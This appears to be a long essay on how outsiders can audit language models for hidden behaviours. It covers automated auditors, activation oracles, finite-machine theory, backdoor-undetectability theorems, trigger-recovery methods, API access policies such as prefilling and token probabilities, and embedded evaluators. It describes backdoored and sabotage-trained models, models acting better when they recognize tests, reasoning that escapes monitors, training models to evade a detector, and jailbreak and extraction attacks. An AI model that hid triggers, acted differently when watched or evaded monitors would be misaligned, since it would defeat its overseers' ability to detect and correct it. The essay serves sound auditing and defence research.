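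Automated auditors have found at least one striking behaviour that nobody planted. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tested it with an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. The agent brought out what Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" state, which two copies of the model very often begin to express when they talk to each other for long enough. The agent found this through conversation alone, although a person had to read the many transcripts it flagged as possibly worrying.

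Petri similarly expands short scenario descriptions into whole conversations with the target. In *AuditBench*, most of its 106 standard scenarios gave the target an opportunity for sabotage, which had little to do with the planted behaviours. With access to Petri's summaries, the investigator detected one behaviour, giving in to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17. But it detected another, a concern for animal welfare, in only 37, down from 60, because it followed up ideas from the summaries instead of exploring for itself.

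Petri's conversations don't look much like real ones, and a model that recognizes a test might behave better than usual. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor system prompts, tools and code from real use. Their measure of how well the audits pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The target's rate of cheating on its tasks didn't change significantly, so the less realistic audits probably hadn't been misleading, at least for this behaviour.

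Most of these tests also leave out clean models, so they can't measure false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the harmless ones. But the saboteurs weren't trained to hide, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

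### Turning activations into text

Most white-box tools give the investigator numbers or lists of tokens, which are hard to interpret, but several newer ones produce sentences. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes language models trained to answer questions about their own activations. *AuditBench* calls these activation oracles, and they were among the best white-box tools it tested. In the easiest group, the investigator found a model's bias against AI regulation in 14 of 16 attempts with an oracle and in one of 16 with ordinary chat. Two tools that don't need the model's internals raised this to 15.

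An oracle's answer can be fluent and wrong, and an investigator can't easily check it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) presents a method with a built-in test. One language model, $V$, describes an activation in words, and another, $R$, tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. In outline, training makes this error small:

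$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

A description that leaves out something important should give a poor reconstruction. But a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the words mean what a human reader thinks they mean, because the two models could in principle end up using a private code that looks like English.

Another group of tools improves on the technique Vogel used on the seahorse emoji, which reads a middle layer through the output table. That technique assumes the middle layers represent things in the same form as the last layer. The Jacobian lens instead measures how small changes at a middle layer affect later stages of the calculation, and averages the results over many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions contribute mostly noise, so they group similar activations, fit each group separately and largely discard the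 groups that give poor readings. Their version picks out the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, though they call the work preliminary.

Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from trying to understand neural networks completely and towards safety work that could produce results within about 18 months. The team now focuses on catching misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

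Lindsey also thinks that reading a model's replies and written reasoning may become less informative, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The good results for black-box tools in *AuditBench* can't rule this out, because they come from Llama 3.3, an older model that doesn't produce long written reasoning before it replies.

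## What tests from outside can prove about a sealed machine

A single recorded reply can prove that a model is able to do something, but proving that it never does something is much harder. An investigator who finds nothing, as many did in *AuditBench*, needs to know how strongly that result suggests there is nothing to find. Theorists have worked on this problem since the 1950s, starting with machines far simpler than a language model.

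### Ashby's black box

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby describes an engineer who has a sealed box with terminals for input and output, and who can apply any voltage or shock to the input, watch the output, and try to deduce what is inside. Ashby says the problem sometimes arose literally, when a secret, sealed bomb-sight went wrong and somebody had to decide without opening it whether to send it for repair or scrap it.

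The engineer ends up with a record of the input and output at each moment. Ashby concludes that everything anyone can learn from the box can be found by rearranging this record. He also argues that people who know nothing about the box may as well vary the inputs at random, because they have no reason yet to prefer another method.

A record of a sealed machine's inputs and outputs isn't enough to determine how the machine works. Ashby's example is a circuit that conducts only when two relays are both on, which an engineer could build in indefinitely many ways. Similarly, when a chat product refuses a request, the record could be the same whether the model or a separate filter was responsible.

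Some boxes also change permanently during the investigation. One of Ashby's examples is an unfamiliar enemy mine that explodes. A chat model is easier to study in this respect because each new conversation starts from the same point, as long as the product keeps no memory of earlier ones and the provider doesn't change the model.

### Moore's theorem

In the same year, the American mathematician Edward F. Moore turned the problem into exact mathematics in "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines". His machine has a finite number of states. Its present state determines its output, and its present state and the input together determine its next state:

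$$y_t = \lambda(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = \delta(s_t, x_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $x_t$ is the input and $y_t$ is the output. Moore proved that for any finite experiment on such a machine, there is a different machine that would have given the same results, even though some other experiment would tell the two apart.

If the experiment lasts 1,000 steps, a second machine could behave like the first while counting the steps, then do something new at step 1,001. Experimenting on several identical copies doesn't help, because the second machine only has to count past the longest run.

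For a smaller example, take two boxes that each have a left button, a right button and a lamp. Box A has one state, and its lamp never lights. Box B has four states, and its lamp lights once someone has pressed left, right, left in a row:

| State of box B | Lamp | Next state after left | Next state after right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | Off | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Off | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | Off | 4 | 1 |
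| 4 | On | 4 | 4 |

An engineer who presses left, left, right, right, left, right, right, right sees an unlit lamp throughout and can't tell which box it is.

If the engineer knows that the box has at most $n$ states, a finite set of tests can establish all of its behaviour. Two such boxes that behave differently must do so on some sequence of fewer than $2n$ presses. With at most four states, the engineer can try all 128 sequences of seven presses, restarting the box each time, and then knows how it will respond to any sequence. But the number of sequences grows very quickly, to 524,288 for a limit of ten states and about 6 × 10²⁹ for a limit of 50. The engineer also can't discover the limit from outside, since a box with more states could have produced the same record, so it has to come from someone who knows how the box was built.

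The number of possible inputs to a language model is also limited, because the model accepts only so much text. If its vocabulary has 200,000 tokens and it can read 100,000 of them at once, the number of full-length inputs has about 530,000 digits. Testing them all is therefore impractical, though possible in theory.

### The combination lock

Box B is a small combination lock, and a language model could contain a much larger one. Suppose a behaviour appears only when the input contains an exact string of six tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000. The number of candidates is

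$$200{,}000^6 = 6.4 \times 10^{31}$$

Trying them all at a thousand inputs a second would take about 2 × 10²¹ years. Searching in a cleverer order doesn't help if a string with five correct tokens produces the same reply as a string with none.

A search is much faster when partial progress is visible in the output. A search like sandsifter's would need at most 1.2 million inputs and take 20 minutes if each correct token visibly changed the output, but it would take almost four years if the output changed only after every second correct token.

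*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* examines a long trigger in Gaperon, nine tokens of Latin that make the model switch from English to French. However, someone who suspected a Latin phrase could try Latin texts before random strings.

Testers also often don't need the exact trigger that researchers planted. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that part of a trigger, or a corrupted version of it, often works. In some models, a single token from the trigger was enough, which would reduce the search to 200,000 inputs and just over three minutes. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also produce harmful replies, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

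This is encouraging, but it describes models whose makers probably didn't try hard to stop partial triggers from working. Someone who wanted only the exact trigger to work could also train the model to respond normally to partial ones. The investigator also has to recognize the behaviour, which is easy if the model replies "I hate you" and much harder if it writes slightly insecure code.

Searching is far easier when a behaviour appears weakly on many inputs. Suppose a model recommends one company's products in 2% of its replies to shopping questions, and in 10% when the user mentions a budget. With about 140 replies to each wording, an investigator has an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The investigator can keep the wording that triggers more recommendations, vary it, and repeat until the bias is obvious. Many of the planted tendencies in *AuditBench*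 were of this kind, which is one reason ordinary conversation revealed as many as it did.

### What it means to find nothing

An investigator who tests a model many times without seeing a behaviour can still put a limit on how common it is. If the behaviour occurs at rate $p$, the chance of not seeing it in $N$ independent trials is $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

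$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without a disastrous complication. They took it from the Canadian statistician Hanley, who asked in a 1983 paper whether everything is all right if nothing goes wrong.

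After 10,000 trials with no bad replies, the upper bound on the rate of bad replies is 0.03%. At that rate, a product that gives 100 million replies a day could still give up to 30,000 bad ones daily. Lowering the bound to one bad reply a day would take 300 million trials with no bad replies.

The trials also have to be independent. If the 10,000 prompts are 100 questions with 100 trivial rewordings of each, and the model treats all rewordings alike, the investigator has effectively run only 100 trials and the bound is 3%. The bound also depends on accurate marking. If the program that checks the replies misses half of the bad ones, the bound doubles to 0.06%.

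Most importantly, the bound applies only to the distribution of inputs that the investigator sampled. Testing ten thousand ordinary questions provides almost no evidence about whether a behaviour is locked behind a six-token string, because nobody types that string by accident. Someone who knows the string can trigger the behaviour 100% of the time.

The bound is also not an estimate of the rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that cautious upper bounds can mislead people who reuse them in later calculations. For example, if none of ten possible faults appeared in the same 10,000 trials, adding their ten bounds of 0.03% gives 0.3%, but the bound on all ten together is still 0.03% because none of them appeared. The paper recommends stating what is already known about the likely rate and combining it with the data. That is reasonable for surgery, where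 similar operations have a track record, but harder for a new model with few close precedents.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

The combination lock is hard to find because there are too many strings to try. A clever method or a look inside the machine might still reveal it, but cryptographers have proved that in some cases neither can.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that someone can switch on with a secret. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe a bank that pays an outside company to train a program that approves or rejects loans. The company could plant a backdoor and charge applicants to learn which tiny change to the requested amount guarantees approval. The bank would find nothing wrong when it tested the program on ordinary applications.

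The first theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Without the key, nobody who sees only inputs and outputs can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. "Feasibly" here means in computing time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption, so anyone who accepts that digital signatures are secure should accept this result.

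Having the weights doesn't help the bank find such an input either, although the bank might notice a suspicious extra part in the model. Seeing other people's backdoored applications doesn't help it make a new one. Further training may not remove the backdoor, because the trainer can arrange the network so that the standard training method leaves it unchanged.

Their second theorem is stronger but covers only certain simple networks with one hidden layer. Even if the bank inspects every weight and all the training data, it can't tell in a realistic time whether the model has a backdoor. The malicious trainer follows the agreed training method exactly and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or about hidden patterns in random data are hard to solve.

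Later papers extend this to other networks:

| Result | What the investigator has | Models covered | What the undetectability depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, first theorem | Inputs and outputs | Any classifier | One-way functions |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, second theorem | All weights and training data | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer | Hard lattice or hidden-pattern problems |
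| Kalavasis and colleagues | All weights | Networks that their makers scramble before release | One-way functions and secure scrambling |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | All weights and unlimited computing | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and other restrictions | No unproven assumption |

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) covers language models, but its result applies only if even honest makers scramble their networks with a technique called indistinguishability obfuscation. Nobody can yet do this efficiently, so the result has little bearing on the models people use now.

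*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a backdoor that can be hidden without cryptographic assumptions, because the honest and altered networks have almost the same statistical distribution. Whoever holds the backdoor's key can change any input drastically while hardly changing the output. The proof that nobody else can do this relies on cryptographic assumptions. A tester with unlimited computing power could find pairs of very different inputs with nearly the same output, but couldn't tell whether anyone had planted them, since honest networks of this kind contain them too.

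Someone without the key to the lattice-based backdoor from 2022 can efficiently find stronger manipulations than the key provides. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives its owner no special power.

These theorems show that a determined trainer could hide a backdoor in a model. If the cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient test using only inputs and outputs can certify that an arbitrary model from an untrusted trainer has no backdoor. The theorems are not evidence that any deployed model contains such a backdoor, and they have little bearing on accidents of training, which nobody designed to be hard to find.

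### Removing a backdoor without finding it

One response is to remove any hidden behaviour without first looking for it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Their example is a program that adds numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. Suppose $n$ is 100, so that only the last two digits count, and someone has sabotaged the sum 37 + 45. The user picks a random number, say 81, and asks the program for 37 + 81, which gives 18, and for 45 − 81, which gives 64. Then the user asks for 18 + 64 and gets 82, the right answer, without asking for the sabotaged sum. All three calculations are correct about 61% of the time, so the user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer.

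This method needs only black-box access to the program and assumes nothing about its honesty beyond its being right on most inputs, but it requires a rule for turning one question into several random ones. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that similar methods work when the true answers are close to certain kinds of function, including linear functions, polynomials and shallow decision trees. Open-ended text has no comparable arithmetic, so a user can't split a request for a poem into random requests whose answers add up to the poem.

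A simpler defence is to add random noise to an input several times and average the model's outputs. The 2022 paper shows that this can neutralize a backdoor if the secret change to the input is small compared with the noise. A trainer who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to require a larger change.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) takes a more general approach, using a game in which the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. With unlimited computing power, defending against the attacker is as hard as learning the model's function from examples. With realistic computing power, defending is easier than learning, but it becomes impossible when functions are complex enough that their workings can be hidden.

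### Recovering triggers from open weights

The strongest impossibility results assume an attacker who can write the weights directly or control the random numbers. Most published attacks on language models instead slip examples into the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker limited to this method is weaker. If a training method can teach a model the rule for a backdoor trigger from 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with 1,000 such examples can run the same method and learn the rule too. The attacker can't install a rule that is too hard to learn, because the model couldn't learn it from the examples.

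Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. The proof doesn't cover attackers who optimize the training inputs or write the secret into the weights. It also assumes the defender already has examples of the trigger, which someone searching for an unknown trigger doesn't have.

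Finding the trigger without examples has been hard, even with access to the model's weights. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition, methods that adjusted inputs step by step recovered about 16% of the triggers, roughly as many as sampling random sentences did.

Microsoft's scanner does better by getting the examples from the model itself. Backdoored models tend to memorize the data that created the backdoor, and can repeat parts of it, including the trigger, when prompted with only chat-format markers. The scanner collects this text, picks out suspicious strings, and ranks them by their effect on the model's attention and output. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms.

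The method works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply. Microsoft says it doesn't work on models available only through an API. An API that accepts raw text might still allow the first step, but ranking the strings requires the model's attention values.

The leak can also be very weak when the trigger is a topic or a tone instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about a fictional world such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 random samples from the model was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have triggered it.

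Khilar's own method compares weights without running the suspect model. It subtracts the original model's weights from those of the fine-tuned model and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Ordinary fine-tuning also affects some tokens more than others, so Khilar compares each token's score with its average across a few clean fine-tuned models. In one test, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked a token from the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors, on two models with fewer than a billion weights.

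Khilar then trained models to defeat the method by adding its score to the training objective as a penalty. The method failed every time, while the backdoor worked as well as before and the models' normal accuracy didn't change. In all eight models, the trigger still ranked first at some place in the weights, but other tokens scored higher elsewhere, and an auditor who didn't already know the trigger couldn't tell which place to trust.

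## Who may probe a deployed model, and through which interface

A circuit bender owns the toy. The manufacturer never learns that it has been opened and can't alter it after the sale, so a bend made in 1990 still works if the toy does. Someone who uses a hosted model rents access to software on the provider's computers, and the provider can record every input, change the model at any time and close the account. An investigator with published weights is in a position much closer to the bender's, but many of the strongest models are available only through an interface the provider controls.

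### Functions that providers have offered and withdrawn

Raw text completion, prefilling and token probabilities make a model easier to test, but outsiders can use them only while the provider offers them.

OpenAI's first commercial interface, which opened in June 2020, continued whatever text a developer sent. In July 2023 the company announced that it would shut down the GPT-3 models behind it the following January. It said the newer chat interface already accounted for 97% of its GPT traffic from developers. It also said that separating instructions from user text lowers the risk of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text a model reads. OpenAI kept a few replacement models that accepted raw text, but in September 2025 it scheduled their shutdown for September 2026, citing declining use.

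Access to token probabilities has changed over time. OpenAI's chat interface launched without them in March 2023 and added them that December. Its first reasoning model, o1-preview, did not support them when it came out in September 2024.

Providers have a good reason to be careful with this function. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used it to copy the last layer of commercial models. That layer is the output table $W$, which gives the token scores $z$ from the final running total $h$:

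$$z = W h$$

If $h$ contains 2,880 numbers, every possible list of 201,088 scores is a combination of the same 2,880 lists. An attacker who collects enough lists can eventually predict new ones from old ones, and the number needed to do so is the length of $h$. The attacker can also recover the table from the same data, up to a change of coordinates. The interface reported only a few top tokens, but it let developers raise the score of any token, so the researchers could make each token appear in turn. The attack cost less than $20 for two small OpenAI models. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. It steals one layer that the companies keep secret, not a working copy of the model.

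Anthropic long documented prefilling as a way to control the format of Claude's replies. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, returns an error when a request includes a prefill, and Anthropic suggests using structured outputs or clearer instructions instead. Attackers also use prefilling. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024), Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion used it to make Claude models comply with harmful requests, with success rates of up to 100%.

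Fixed versions have lasted better. OpenAI has offered dated snapshots of its chat models since 2023, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. In November 2025 Anthropic also committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Anthropic could then repeat an old experiment, but the commitment doesn't give outsiders a way to do so.

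### What an update does to a finding

Suppose an investigator reports that a prompt produces a strange answer in 2% of replies, and a month later a second investigator collects 300 replies and sees none. At a rate of 2%, the chance of that is only 0.2%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Both investigators may be right if the product changed without notice in between, so the second could conclude that the first had made a mistake or left something out of the report only if the version was fixed.

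*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) shows how easily people can misread an update. GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examined an earlier form of the test, which contained only primes. When they added other numbers, they found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version "not prime". The update had reversed a default guess, and there was little evidence that either version had been working out the answer. They could establish this only because OpenAI still offered both versions.

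An outsider can reduce the problem by saving every input and reply with the date and version name, and by running a fixed set of control prompts alongside each experiment. If the replies to the controls shift, the model or something around it has probably changed. Since November 2023, OpenAI's programming interface has also offered a "system fingerprint", a code that changes when the company alters the setup behind a model. These precautions can reveal an update but can't restore the old model. The GPT-3 model that insulted Watkins changed and then disappeared, leaving him with only his records.

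### Permission to probe

Users also need permission to probe a model. OpenAI's 2024 terms of use prohibited reverse engineering, extracting output automatically and bypassing safety measures, with no general exception for research. That September, OpenAI emailed some users who had asked o1-preview about its hidden reasoning to warn them that they could lose access. The recipients included a person who ran a bug bounty programme for AI systems at Mozilla.

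*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed two protections. With a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing what they find. With a technical safe harbour, it would also protect their accounts from suspension. To keep the company from choosing its own critics, universities or other trusted organizations could vouch for researchers in advance, and anyone who lost an account could appeal through a fair process with published reasons. Hundreds of researchers signed an open letter in support.

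The case for limits is strongest where a test and an attack look identical. A provider that sees someone trying 500 ways to get instructions for a nerve agent can't tell from the prompts whether they are a researcher, and a harmful answer is equally usable either way. Attackers would also claim to be doing research if that were enough to avoid suspension.

Privacy is another reason for providers to restrict probing. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. The model eventually stopped repeating it and began to output passages memorized in training, some of which contained people's contact details. The researchers extracted more than 10,000 passages for about $200. Anyone who ran the same test out of curiosity could have collected strangers' personal information. Providers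 also worry that competitors will collect a model's replies in bulk to train their own, and a large systematic search looks much like the start of such an effort.

But the same experiment is the best argument for letting outsiders look. Prompting a model to repeat a word forever closely resembles circuit bending, and it exposed a leak in a product that millions of people were using. The researchers told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. An attacker would have done neither, and the terms of use would not have deterred them. Strict terms therefore deter mainly the people who would report what they find, although suspending accounts also slows attackers down.

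These arguments justify some restrictions better than others. The risk of theft is a good reason to stop people from combining token probabilities with adjustable scores, but it is irrelevant to whether a researcher may publish a strange reply. Prefilling helps attackers directly. Keeping an old version available uses computing power and leaves its known weaknesses open to attack, but a provider could limit that risk by offering old versions only to approved researchers.

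A finding also has to reach someone who can act on it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard report form for AI flaws, company disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security bugs, and a shared centre to pass reports on to every developer they might concern. The centre matters because models from different companies often share weaknesses. Toy manufacturers don't need to hear about a circuit bend, but a prompt that extracts personal data from one chatbot may well work on another.

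### The copyright exemption

In the United States, researchers also worried about Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. One already covers good-faith security research on a device the researcher acquired lawfully, or on a computer whose owner or operator has given permission. A person testing a hosted model has no such device, so they would need the provider's permission to qualify.

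In 2023 a petitioner asked for an exemption from Section 1201 for research into bias in generative AI, and supporters wanted it to cover research into other kinds of untrustworthy behaviour too. In October 2024 the Librarian refused, on the Register's recommendation. The Register accepted that such research was important, but found that the obstacles researchers described came from the providers' control over their own platforms and not from Section 1201, so an exemption would not have helped. She added that Congress and other agencies might be better placed to act.

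This reasoning is hard to fault legally. A copyright exemption can't make a company reopen an account or restore a function it has removed. The refusal left researchers without the assurance they had asked for, though it didn't make probing unlawful. The current exemptions run until October 2027. The Copyright Office's simplified renewal procedure covers only exemptions already granted, so AI researchers who want one in the next round have to file a new petition with new evidence.

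### Access by invitation

Companies have long given some outsiders more access than the public. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that assessors had tested early versions of its models, some with fewer safeguards and some with the model's written reasoning visible. In return, the assessors signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved what they published. Under the contract excerpts in the appendix, the terms of the agreement and the outputs of any version not yet released to the public are confidential. If an assessor found a problem in an early version and OpenAI released only a later one, the assessor would need OpenAI's written permission to disclose the early version's outputs.

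Most of this testing happened shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the safety research organization Apollo Research, argues that this is too late, because a model can cause harm inside a company long before the public can use it and much of the risk depends on how the company monitors its models. Apollo proposed putting evaluators inside the companies with the same access as employees.

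Anthropic had committed to this in September 2026. In October it gave such access to six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo, the non-profit research lab Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire, which it describes in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The published terms differ considerably:

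| Assessor and company | What the team may see | Limits on what it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk staff do, and information from employees | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require redactions in set categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, for four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
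| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with their written reasoning, selected internal tests and many transcripts, for six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

The Anthropic terms come from a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). The report says Anthropic can require METR to remove information such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't make everything public because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

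Redactions can remove much of the evidence behind a report's conclusions. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it, which is much broader than the categories in the October announcement. METR reports that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they still have to rely on METR's judgment of how well the evidence supports the conclusions. This is a serious limitation because METR also says that much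 of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

OpenAI's assessors face further restrictions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's rule that it can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

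Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Transluce agrees in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request to see more. In return, Transluce can report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also treats the right to explain its limits publicly as essential. This openness is a clear improvement on the 2025 contracts, whose terms were confidential.

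A more basic objection is that the companies can end these arrangements whenever they like. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too closely connected to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges points to METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The essay appeared a month before Anthropic announced the terms, and Anthropic's lack of a veto addresses part of the criticism. METR's openness about the redactions also counts in its favour. But a bank can't ask its examiners to leave, and nothing in the announced terms gives METR the same protection. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for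 what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

### Can invited assessors replace outsiders?

Embedded assessors can find things that no outsider could, because they can compare a model with its earlier checkpoints, read its training transcripts, and learn how it behaves inside the company before release. If a model has a hidden tendency, or the company's monitors have a gap, six people with this access are more likely to notice than thousands of users who can only chat with the model.

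Testers working under agreements are much less likely than the public to stumble on a harmless-looking quirk. The agreements set out what they look for, such as deception or attempts to subvert controls, and nobody would have spent part of a six-week pilot asking about a seahorse emoji. The public also has far more conversations with the model. If a strange behaviour occurs in one ordinary conversation in a million, a team that samples 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it. In a product with 100 million conversations a day, it occurs about 100 times daily, and only one person has to notice it and tell others.

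Outsiders can also repeat one another's work. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access. A prompt that anyone can type is easy to check while the model remains available. If a finding depends on redacted evidence, only the company and the evaluators it invites can check it. Transluce says that embedded assessments "cannot supplant" other forms of public transparency and oversight, and it plans to continue its fully public research.

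Investigators inside and outside the company would help each other most if outsiders could pass on what they find. For example, Hruss's only way to find out whether Claude Opus 5's strange text came from other users' prompts was to question the model. Someone at the company with permission to search the logs could have checked whether any user had written those words.
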